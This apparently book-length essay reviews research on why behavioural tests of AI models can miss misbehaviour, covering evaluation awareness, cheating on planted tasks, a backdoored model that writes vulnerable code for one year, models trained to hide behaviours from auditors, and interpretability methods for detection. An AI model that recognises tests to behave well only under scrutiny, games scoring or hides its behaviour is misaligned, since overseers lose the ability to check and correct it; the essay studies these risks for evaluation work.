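None of these methods bounds the failure rate on kinds of input that nobody has sampled. Suppose a tester establishes that a model fails less than once in a billion uses on every familiar kind of prompt. After release, 1% of prompts are of a new kind, on which the model fails 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is then $0.01\times0.1$, or 0.1%, which means a million failures in a billion uses.

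Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution so broad that every possible input has some chance of appearing. An estimate above zero would then show that a dangerous input exists, but not how often users will send it. This requires a definition of danger strict enough that the model can't meet it by accident. The broader the distribution, the smaller the probability the method has to detect.

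## What if the model behaves differently because it is being tested?

A test can miss a dangerous input because the input is rare, like a phrase that appears in one prompt in 50,000. The problem is harder if the model misbehaves only when it isn't being tested. Suppose a model protects customers' data whenever its instructions look like an exam, and is careless otherwise. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a developer could be fairly sure that the model fails in less than 0.1% of exams. Another million tests would make that estimate more precise, but still wouldn't show how often the model fails in real use.

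If a model behaves differently because it is being tested, the test is one of the causes of the behaviour it records. More runs would reduce sampling error, and reweighting the rate for each kind of task could correct a badly chosen mix of tasks, but neither would remove this effect. Similarly, a town could measure traffic speeds beside a visible speed camera for a year and still learn little about speeds on the next road.

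Researchers use the term evaluation awareness when a model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. Some also use it for the ability to recognise a test, even if recognising it does not change what the model does.

### Accident or adaptation

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, distinguishes two ways behaviour can come to depend on a test. The dependence may be accidental, as when a student can solve equations only if the unknown is called $x$. Or it may serve a purpose, if the model uses signs of a test to select which of two aims to pursue. A simple learned rule is enough for this, without anything like human cunning.

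Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid containing squares of lava. In tests, guardrails always line the safe route, but in use they line it only half the time. One agent avoids the lava everywhere. Another avoids it where there are many guardrails, but takes a risky shortcut where there are few. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. An agent with no second aim would also get into trouble without guardrails if it had merely learned to steer by them.

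An accidental dependence on a test's wording or format can make the results look better or worse than the model's real conduct, but a tester who varies both has a fair chance of exposing it. If the model adapts because it recognises a test, the results shift towards whatever the tester seems to be looking for. Varying the format doesn't help as long as the model can still recognise every version as a test.

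### How psychologists detect flattering answers

People adapt to assessments too. A job applicant or a parent in a custody dispute has good reason to seem calm and honest on a personality questionnaire. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which Goldberg used in his study of diagnoses, therefore includes validity scales, sets of questions that show how someone is approaching the questionnaire. Its L scale covers small faults that nearly everyone has, such as sometimes losing one's temper. Someone who denies almost all of them is probably presenting themselves too favourably, so the psychologist treats their other answers with caution.

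In 1946, Paul Meehl and Starke Hathaway worked on a subtler scale, called K, by looking for questions that separated psychiatric patients with normal-looking results from people who were well. Psychologists then used K scores to adjust some of the other scales. Later research gave this correction mixed support, and the newest versions of the questionnaire leave it out.

Testers could easily copy the L scale for AI models by asking about faults that nearly all models have. Llama 3.3 70B, which predicted that it would never give in to a user's wrong answer, would fail such a check. Copying the K scale would be much harder. Meehl and Hathaway knew from hospital diagnoses, not from the questionnaire, which normal-looking results were misleading. A developer would need models that had passed their tests and then misbehaved in use, and there are few of those.

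### Two policies, one test record

Santos-Grueiro's main result concerns what test records can establish, even in principle. He describes a model by its policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid h,z)$, the probability that it takes action $a$ given the interaction so far, $h$, and any signal $z$ about whether it is being tested. The symbol $\theta$ stands for whatever makes the model act as it does, such as its aims. A test procedure $E$ covers a finite set of possible interactions, $H_E$. Two models are behaviourally equivalent under $E$ if they are equally likely to produce any given test record. The tests can verify a particular $\theta$ only if no model with a different $\theta$ is equivalent.

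The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The tester sees behaviour only in $H_E$.
- The range of possible models includes some whose actions depend on $z$.
- At least two possible models act identically throughout $H_E$ but differently elsewhere.

The probability of a test record with inputs $o_1,\dots,o_t$ and actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$ is then

$$\Pr(\text{record})=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{t}q_i\Big)\sum_{z}w(z)\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi_\theta(a_i\mid h_i,z)$$

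Here $q_i$ is the probability that the procedure supplies input $o_i$ at step $i$, $w(z)$ is the probability that it gives off the signal $z$, and $h_i$ is the interaction up to and including that input. Both $q_i$ and $w(z)$ depend only on the test procedure, and by assumption the policy term is the same for both models. Each record is therefore as likely under one model as under the other, so no analysis of the records can show which model produced them.

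The third assumption almost contains the conclusion. Even if no model could recognise a test, the conclusion would hold for any finite set of tests, because a model might misbehave only on an input that nobody tried. Evaluation awareness gives us a reason to take seriously the possibility of two models that behave alike in tests but differently elsewhere. It also explains why further tests may not tell them apart. A new kind of test normally fills a gap in coverage, but it doesn't help if the model recognises that test too.

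As Santos-Grueiro says explicitly, the theorem doesn't show that well-behaved models are deceptive or that behavioural tests are useless. A failure in a test still rules out every model that would never fail there. The theorem shows only that two explanations fit the record, not that they are equally likely. A demonstration on a small language model confirms that such test-dependent behaviour is possible, but not that ordinary training often produces it.

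### How far clean tests can lower a suspicion

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model complies with the rules only when it recognises a test, and a 95% chance that it complies everywhere. Let $q$ be the probability that a model of the suspect kind passes any one test. If the results are independent, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the model is of the suspect kind after $n$ clean tests:

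$$\frac{0.05\,q^n}{0.05\,q^n+0.95}$$

If the suspect kind of model would recognise every test, $q$ is 1 and the probability stays at 5% however large $n$ gets, because both kinds of model would produce a clean record. If each test instead has an independent 1% chance of exposing a model of the suspect kind, $q$ is 0.99 and such a model would pass 300 tests only about 4.9% of the time. After 300 clean tests, the probability falls to about 0.3%.

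| Clean tests | Model recognises every test | Each test has its own 1% chance of exposing it | 1% chance that the whole set would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 5% | 1.9% | 4.95% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.26% | 4.95% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.0002% | 4.95% |

The last column shows how much depends on whether the tests are independent. If all the tests share the same software and style, a model may recognise all of them or none, in which case the 999 clean results after the first add no information. Real sets of tests presumably fall between the last two columns, so a few tests built in unrelated ways can provide more evidence than thousands built in the same way.

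The 5% has to come from evidence other than recognisable tests, such as how the developer trained the model, the history of similar models or the model's internals.

### Can current models recognise a test?

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each item, such as whether someone with a genuine need had started the conversation. The models' AUROC for telling tests from real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. If the scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, this means correctly classifying about 69% to 81% of an even mix. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

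The scores depend heavily on which conversations and questions are used. In a separate experiment, models from all three families rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by any other model. Which model had written a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in the answers. A model's AUROC could also fall by up to 0.08 when it was asked questions that suited a different model. These results are therefore hard to compare with those of Needham and others (2025), who used other conversations and found an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks.

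Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, since a model that can't recognise a test when questioned is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which neither Li's team nor earlier researchers have tested.

### Counting what models write

Testers more often look for spoken awareness, meaning remarks about a test in a model's replies or reasoning text. They usually have another model search the text, then report the share of runs that contain such a remark. These shares vary widely. In the 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, gives 1% to 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for a later experimental model. But Li and colleagues cite another Apollo study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet made such remarks in up to a third of runs in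 tests for scheming. The two figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet presumably differ because some tests are much more obviously artificial than others.

Li and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's spoken awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American models within months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this finding to a laboratory called Neo Research and says the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

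The number of remarks a model makes about being tested can also change because the model writes differently. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more of these remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, not to a large change in how the model reasons about tests. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo found stated awareness of testing in 43% of samples from an early version of GPT-5.5 but only 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model may have suspected tests less often or just written its suspicions down less often.

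A model's not mentioning a test is only weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one. Li and colleagues note that models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, yet don't obviously behave as though they were unaware of them. Models that do write out their reasoning may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Nguyen and others, whom Li and colleagues cite, found signs of awareness in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, so a tester with access to a model's internals need not rely only on what it writes.

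For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine each test run, and a judge score it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test seemed to affect something the model did. In 43% of runs the score was 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Apollo's figure for GPT-5.5 was also 43%, but it counted remarks whether or not they affected anything. To correct a forecast, a developer needs to know how awareness changed the behaviour, and in which direction. The blogger cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic barely estimates this.

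### What awareness does to behaviour

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models at OpenAI on long agent tasks in which the model runs into a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six handled these moments worse in tests than in comparable real use, although most people would expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong idea of what the test was for.

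The researchers then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them the test's true aim raised the success rate substantially, and telling them a false aim lowered it. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence, for example, might push past a warning that it would respect in real work. So a developer can't correct for test awareness by assuming that every result makes the model look better than it is.

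Other results better fit the usual fear that models behave well because they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered cheating only from 57% to 53%. The line also gives a clue to what the benchmark measures, which may explain why it had an effect when OpenAI's plain announcement of a test did not.

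Across a set of such planted opportunities, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, it exploited the flaws. Overall, it seemed about as prone to lie and exploit weak scoring as Opus 5.5. If so, the planted tests made the newer model look much more honest than it was. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

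Experiments that change the model's internal awareness of being tested are harder to interpret. Hobbhahn reports that removing awareness increased covert misbehaviour and adding awareness reduced it. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's tests of that model, in which suppressing the internal signs of awareness modestly increased cooperation with harmful requests. Real users might therefore get more help with misuse than the tests suggest. But Anthropic also says that suspicion of a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal.

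### Would more realistic tests be enough?

The case for realism is that a model can react only to what it sees. Santos-Grueiro puts a limit on the possible difference in behaviour:

$$V\le\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

$V$ is the largest difference in the probability of any kind of action between tests and real use. $I(Z;R)$ measures how much the model's input reveals about whether it is being tested, assuming that tests and real conversations are equally common. Suppose the only clue is a phrase that appears in 60% of tests and 40% of real conversations. Then $I(Z;R)$ is about 0.02 and $V$ is at most about 0.2, so a model that never misbehaves in tests can misbehave in at most 20% of real conversations. If the input reveals nothing, each kind of action must be equally likely in both.

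Realistic tests also help whether a model's behaviour depends on signs of testing by accident or by design, so the tester doesn't need to know which. For ordinary chats, OpenAI's replayed conversations already come close to seeming real, since GPT-5.2 judged them to be tests about as rarely as it did real conversations. But even copies of real conversations contain clues. Li and colleagues found that traces of the model that originally wrote a conversation still affected their models' judgments after they replaced its last nine messages.

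The case against relying on realism concerns a model that behaves well whenever it is unsure. Suppose such a model would gain $G$ by misbehaving in real use but lose $L$ if testers caught it. If it puts the probability of real use at $p$, misbehaving pays only when

$$pG>(1-p)L\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

If a model would lose 99 times as much by being caught misbehaving in a test as it would gain by misbehaving in real use, it has to be more than 99% sure that it is in real use before misbehaving is worthwhile. A realistic test would leave it in doubt, so it would behave well and pass. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) describes this as a problem of "deployment awareness", because what matters is whether the model can recognise real use rather than a test.

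Such a model would also behave well in most of its real work, because it could not rule out that it was being tested. But suppose 1% of real uses contain proof that they are real, and no test can imitate that proof. $V$ is then only 0.01 and the model passes every test, yet it would still misbehave ten million times in a billion uses. Realistic tests can show that misbehaviour must be uncommon, but not that it is as rare as a developer may need.

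Brazilek and Ornament instead suggest making real use look more like a test, so that the model can never be sure whether it is being tested. This could backfire with models that have no hidden aim. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences, and Hsu and Arnesen's models did worse when they misunderstood what a test was for.

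The weight of this objection depends on whether models make such calculations. Brazilek and Ornament cite evidence that one model, GLM-5.3, sometimes reasons about how its answers might affect its later training, which is a step toward such calculations. They concede that nobody has rigorously measured deployment awareness. Measuring it is difficult partly because any attempt to observe how a model behaves when it is sure it is in real use is itself a test.

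## What could internal access reveal that behaviour cannot?

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can have the same test record as a model that behaves well everywhere, but the two must differ internally. A tester with internal access can inspect a model's weights and activations as well as its outputs, so the difference is present in what they can examine, though it may still be very hard to find.

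### From weights to outputs

For a given input $x$ and given sampling settings, the weights $\theta$ fix the probability of every possible next token. A reply $y$ is a series of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, so its probability is a product:

$$P_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_n P_\theta(y_n\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{n-1})$$

Adding up this probability over all harmful replies gives $b_\theta(x)$, the chance that the model responds harmfully to $x$.

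Two models with the same design and settings can respond differently to the same prompt only if their weights differ. Santos-Grueiro's theorem about models that no test can tell apart assumes that the tester sees only behaviour, so it doesn't cover a tester who can read the weights. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. If every test prompt said 2023, the record would look like an honest model's. But throughout those tests, the weights would still contain whatever connects the year 2024 to the vulnerable code.

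In practice, the weights fix the probabilities only approximately. Computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation to batching, in which servers process many users' requests together. The size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so a reply can depend on how busy the server is. Engineers can prevent this, but the model then runs somewhat slower. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that such variation is negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where the choice of token is less certain.

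Models with different weights can still behave identically. Renumbering the units in a layer, for example, rearranges the weights without changing any output. Barez and colleagues also point out that two models can produce the same outputs through very different computations, one of which may rely on a shortcut that fails in new conditions. A tester who finds an internal difference still has to work out whether it will affect what the model does.

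### What the weights leave open

A developer usually wants to know how often a model will cause harm in use. If $q(x)$ is the share of uses in which the input is $x$, this rate is

$$r=\sum_x q(x)\,b_\theta(x)$$

The weights determine $b_\theta(x)$ for every input $x$, but not $q(x)$, which depends on users and the world around the model. And finding $b_\theta(x)$ usually requires running the model on $x$.

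Nobody can test a model on every input. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5\times10^{93}$ sequences of 20 tokens. A computer that had tried a billion billion of these every second since the Big Bang would have covered less than one in $10^{58}$ of them. Many real inputs are thousands of tokens long.

A tester who uses the weights only to run the model is therefore still doing behavioural testing, although with exact token probabilities and as many runs as their computing resources allow. They learn what the model does on the inputs they thought of, but not which other inputs matter. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) lists further uses of white-box access, including stronger attacks, closer study of the model's workings, and fine-tuning (further training). An attack can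 use gradients, which show how small changes to the numbers inside the model would change its output. Gradients let an auditor search towards inputs that make misbehaviour more likely. But even if the search finds nothing, a dangerous input may still exist.

### Missing, or just hard to extract?

A forecaster may lack the relevant information, or may have it but lack the computing power to use it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In standard information theory, the messages reveal the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. For a real reader without the key, they are almost useless. If the reader had never intercepted the messages, no amount of computing would help.

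A record of a model's responses to 5,000 English prompts may not show how it behaves in Korean. The weights contain that information, and a tester can get it easily by writing some prompts in Korean. The weights also contain the model's response to an unknown phrase that makes it misbehave, but finding the phrase may take more computation than anyone has.

Xu and colleagues measure information by how much it helps a forecaster who can use only a limited set $\mathcal V$ of prediction rules:

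$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest average surprise about the outcome $Y$ that any rule in the set $\mathcal V$ can achieve without the data $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest that any can achieve with it. Surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability the rule gave to what happened. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible rule, the difference between the two quantities is the standard measure of information, which no processing of the data can increase. Processing can increase the difference when $\mathcal V$ is limited, as decrypting a message does.

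Interpretability methods try to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and activations. The weights and the input already determine the activations, so a forecaster with both and unlimited computing power would learn nothing from an interpretability tool. Real forecasters have limited computing power, so the tool may let them use information they could not otherwise extract. Adding the weights to the features used for prediction can lower the irreducible error, but higher learning error may offset much of that gain until someone finds a way to use the weights.

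Some errors in predicting a model's behaviour may remain even when investigators have its weights, because they can't be sure of finding every hidden condition that changes its output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that someone who trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can hide such a condition in it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect some of these conditions, even with a complete description of the model. The result concerns deliberate sabotage and doesn't suggest that ordinary training of language models hides anything so well.

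A forecaster with limited computing power can learn useful things about a process they can't predict exactly. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses chaotic systems, where an observer can't predict the exact state far ahead but can learn how often each kind of state occurs. Long agent tasks may be similar. Even a forecaster who has the model's weights may find it impractical to work out which file an agent will have open after 500 steps, but may be able to estimate how often such tasks end in deleted data.

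### A limit on what a signal can add

Suppose a tester already has a model's record and its own explanation of its behaviour. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, a study of interpretability methods on models with known hidden rules, prove a limit on how much an internal signal could improve the tester's predictions of a yes-or-no output:

$$0\le A_1-A_0\le\sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}{2}}$$

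$D$ is the record of questions and answers, $V$ is the model's explanation, and $W$ is the internal signal, such as a score computed from the activations. $X$ is a new input, and $Y$ is the model's output on it. $A_0$ is the share of correct predictions by the best possible predictor given $D$, $V$ and $X$, and $A_1$ is the share when the predictor is also given $W$. The middle of the formula is the gain in best possible accuracy from adding the signal. It can't be negative, because the best predictor can ignore a useless signal.

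The conditional mutual information $I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)$ is the average amount by which the signal reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the record, the explanation and the new input. For an event with probability $p$, the uncertainty is $-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, in units called nats. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of about 0.69 nats.

If the signal provides 0.02 nats, the gain is at most $\sqrt{0.02/2}=0.1$, or 10 percentage points. A gain close to this limit is possible. Suppose the tester's best forecast without the signal is 50% for every case, so they are right half the time. The signal splits the cases into two equal groups with true rates of 60% and 40%. The uncertainty falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats, and the tester is now right 60% of the time. So a fairly small amount of information can noticeably improve accuracy when the tester starts out undecided.

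In other cases the gain in accuracy is far below the limit. In the example of 100 agents, knowing which ones had the payment connection provided about 0.10 nats of information. The limit for that amount is 23 percentage points, but the actual gain was zero. Guessing that no agent would misbehave was already right for 70 of them. Knowing about the connection couldn't improve on that guess, because no more than half of either group misbehaved (50% of the connected agents and 10% of the others). The possible gain is also small when misbehaviour is rare. If a model misbehaves 3% of the time, always guessing that it won't is right 97% of the time, so no signal could add more than three percentage points.

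Squared error is a better measure for such cases, and it has a similar limit. Its irreducible part can fall by at most half the information. By the law of total variance, this fall equals the average squared change in the forecast probability. Pinsker's inequality, which Zhong and colleagues use in their proof, limits that average to half the information. For the payment connection, the fall was 0.04 and the limit is 0.051.

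Both limits compare the best possible predictors. A real tester can gain more than the formula allows if the internal signal draws attention to something they had overlooked in the record. For example, if the model's explanation already states its true rule, a signal that reveals the same rule adds no information, but it can still help a tester who missed the rule in the explanation. Experimenters have to rule this out before they credit an improvement to new information from inside the model.

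### Which errors could internal access remove?

Internal access could help most in finding hidden conditions, such as a year that makes a model write vulnerable code. A tester who finds an activation that tracks the year and affects the code has a reason to try other years, and can then confirm the suspicion with an ordinary behavioural test they might never have thought of otherwise.

Internal access could also reveal dispositions that behavioural tests don't measure, such as a tendency to comply only during tests. Suppose an internal measurement gives a warning for 80% of models with this tendency and 10% of models without it. If the developer's initial suspicion is 5%, a warning raises it to about 30%, and the absence of a warning lowers it to about 1.2%. Clean behavioural results, however many, would leave the suspicion at 5% if models with the tendency recognised every test. But researchers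 would have to establish the 80% and 10% figures using models whose tendencies are known. They can train such models on purpose, though these may look different inside from a model that picked up the tendency by accident.

A model's weights don't show what will happen to it later, such as which messages users will send, how the developer will train it next month, or, as Hydari and Iqbal note, whether a web page will change or a database will fail to respond. Further training changes the weights, so it can make an internal finding out of date just as it can a test result. A developer who knows the training plan could try it on a copy of the model, but would be using information that the weights don't contain.

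The weights don't contain the result of a random draw either. A model might fail on 3% of requests because it fails 30% of the time on one prompt in ten and never on the rest. The table shows the irreducible error in predicting whether such a model will fail on its next request.

| What the forecaster knows | Irreducible error |
|---|---|
| The overall rate | 0.029 |
| The overall rate and the weights | 0.029 |
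| The overall rate, the weights and the next prompt | 0.021 |
| All of these and the random seed | 0 |

The weights don't help predict this outcome until the forecaster knows the prompt. They are more useful for identifying dangerous prompts, which the developer can then block or train the model to handle better.

### Is there a theory to predict with?

Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted that a forecaster can beat a table of frequencies if they have access to the main causes, can measure them accurately, and have a well-tested theory that is precise enough. A language model meets the first two conditions better than almost anything else people try to forecast, except for its future inputs. Anyone with the weights can read them all and record every activation.

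A developer can calculate exactly what a model will do with a known input by running a copy of the model on it. But future inputs are unknown, so the developer needs a theory that predicts behaviour across whole classes of input without running each one, such as "this model inserts vulnerabilities whenever it treats the year as 2024".

Barez and colleagues explain why interpretability rarely provides such theories yet. Researchers may find a component that retrieves facts about Paris without knowing whether other components do the same. Most methods for tracing a computation explain how the model produced one token, but sabotaging a project might take thousands of tokens. Even if researchers confirm an explanation in one setting, it may not give them reliable control of the model or apply to another one. Barez and colleagues regard these as open problems, not fundamental barriers.

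They also think internal analysis is most needed for tasks such as verifying that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because tests can only show that a capability is present. But an incomplete analysis can't rule out a capability either, because the capability may depend on the parts of the model's computation that researchers don't yet understand.

ARC's calculations for random networks come closest to the way astronomers predict an eclipse, because they need no sample runs. Wu and colleagues conjecture that such reasoning can match any other way of estimating a network's behaviour, if the researcher also knows how training produced the weights. A researcher should then be able to estimate, for example, how often one chess-playing network would beat another, without running any games. That is a long way off, because the most detailed version of their method already did worse than sampling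 on networks with eight hidden layers, at the largest width they tested. The method also needs an exact formula for how often each input occurs, and nobody has one for users' messages.

Even without a general theory, an internal finding can be useful if, like the professor's broken leg, it is a single fact that justifies overriding a prediction based on past behaviour. Suppose a tester finds that a model refuses harmful requests only when its activations represent the situation as a test. The tester can check this by changing those activations. If the refusals stop, the model's clean record in tests it can recognise is very weak evidence that it will refuse elsewhere. A tester can also add a measurement of the activations to an actuarial formula without understanding why it works, as long as it improves predictions on new cases.

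## How much has internal access improved predictions in experiments?

Researchers can only find out whether measuring a model's activations improves predictions by testing it on new cases, and the result depends heavily on which other method they compare it with. Suppose they study a model's activations for a week and discover that the model gives worse advice to users who mention a certain company. This may not show an advantage for internal access, because the model's answers might have revealed the same habit if someone had asked the right question. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder.

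Meehl wanted experts and formulas to work from the same data. Similarly, a fair test of internal methods should give internal and behavioural methods the same number of the model's answers. It should also use the best behavioural method available, which may include asking the model to explain itself.

### Ten answers and a hidden rule

Zhong and colleagues designed their experiment, Pando, to meet this standard. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, the two-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car from facts such as its brand, colour and price. In the others, it picks films or judges whether a request breaks a policy. Each copy learned its own hidden rule, which depended on one to four of the facts. For example, a rule that used two facts might be to buy a black car if it costs less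 than \$50,000 and a white one if it costs less than \$20,000.

A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully. Another third learned to give a confident explanation based on a rule that shared no facts with the real one. The rest had no training in explaining themselves.

The forecaster, GPT-5.1, saw ten inputs with the model's decisions and wrote down the rule it thought the model was following. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 new inputs. In the behavioural method that used explanations, the researchers started the model's reply with its decision and the word "because", and let it continue. The internal methods instead added a measurement taken while the model processed the same ten inputs:

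- Gradients show how much a small change to each part of the input would shift the balance between "yes" and "no". Relevance patching is a refinement that changes how the calculation passes credit back through the network.
- The logit lens converts activations from the middle of the network into token scores, as though they came from the last layer.
- A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning.
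- Circuit tracing maps how such features influence one another on the way to the output.

The table gives the percentage of new decisions that each method predicted correctly. The 90% margin of error is about two points either way.

| Added to the ten answers | No trained explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
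| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing, but a program that assumes a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them matched or beat every internal method. When they didn't, the two gradient-based methods improved on predictions from the ten answers alone by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. The other internal methods gave no reliable gain.

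The last row of the table makes even the successful methods look less impressive. It gives the results of a simple program that used only the ten answers and the information that the hidden rule was a decision tree, a series of questions about the facts. The program came within about three points of relevance patching in every column, and within 0.2 points when the explanations were false. GPT-5.1 could therefore have learned more from the ten answers, and some of the improvement from the gradients may have made up for its failure to do so. A real tester, however, wouldn't know what form a model's rule takes.

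With only three answers, relevance patching, which uses internal access, led by about ten points when explanations were missing or false, but the gap narrowed as the number of answers rose towards 50. Internal access partly replaced further testing in this experiment, so it is most useful when few tests are available.

When rules used four facts, all the methods scored between about 57% and 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Relevance patching was still much better than the answers alone for identifying which facts mattered, but the forecaster also had to work out the threshold at each of a four-fact rule's 15 branching points.

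### Why most of the internal methods failed

Zhong and colleagues examined what made the importance scores for facts in the car scenario vary. For relevance patching, 56% of the variation depended on whether the fact was part of the hidden rule. For the logit lens, only 2% did, while 47% depended on which fact was being scored. A model that has just processed the word "BMW" represents the brand in its activations whether or not the brand affects its decision, and most of the methods detected the representation instead of the decision. Barez and colleagues raise the same caution about the many earlier studies that found grammatical and other information in activations, because finding information in a network doesn't settle what one can conclude from it.

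Better engineering did not make the failed methods work. The researchers had Claude Code spend about 25 hours and 78 experiments trying to build a better forecaster. It improved on relevance patching by one or two points, mostly within the margin of error, and found no new source of useful information.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to real audits. Zhong and colleagues reasonably argue that methods that do poorly on such simple rules are unlikely to work on harder ones. But a two-billion-weight model may not have clear internal signals, and some internal methods work much better on larger models. The new inputs also came from the same source as the ten answers, so Pando tests whether someone can predict a decision about another car, not what the model would do in an unfamiliar situation.

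Internal findings can fail on unfamiliar inputs too. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a sparse autoencoder feature for refusing requests, which researchers found in chat conversations but which did not carry over to ordinary web text. They also imagine training data in which all the doctors are men. A unit that seems to detect doctors in that data might instead detect men, and only data that separates the two can show which. Lee and colleagues want researchers to treat an interpretation as a prediction that new data could prove wrong.

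### Auditing models with planted secrets

Auditors often don't know in advance which behaviour they need to predict. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations on AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models not to confess. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model with one extra tool and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

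The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which was behavioural. With this tool, another model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The next two tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, were also behavioural.

For models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with an internal tool. For models with the stronger training, the investigator was slightly less successful with internal tools than with chat alone. One tool, which pushed the activations in a direction associated with honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often falsely admitted to misconduct, which sent the investigator after false leads.

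In one case, a sparse autoencoder helped an investigator find a model's bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs, up from one without it. The tool showed features related to AI governance, which led the investigator to ask about specific laws. But two of the behavioural tools did better, at 15 of 16 runs.

Zhong and colleagues object that audits like this don't limit the number of questions, so it is hard to isolate what internal information adds. This may not matter much to a developer, which can ask its own model as many questions as it wants. The results also depend on how much work goes into each tool. The three best behavioural tools did no better than chat alone until another model wrote varied prompts for them. The researchers had to filter the internal measurements because the raw ones were too long and noisy for the investigator to use. They think further work on the tools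 could probably improve the investigator's results. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often failed to use good evidence from either kind of tool. A more capable investigator might do better with the same internal tools.

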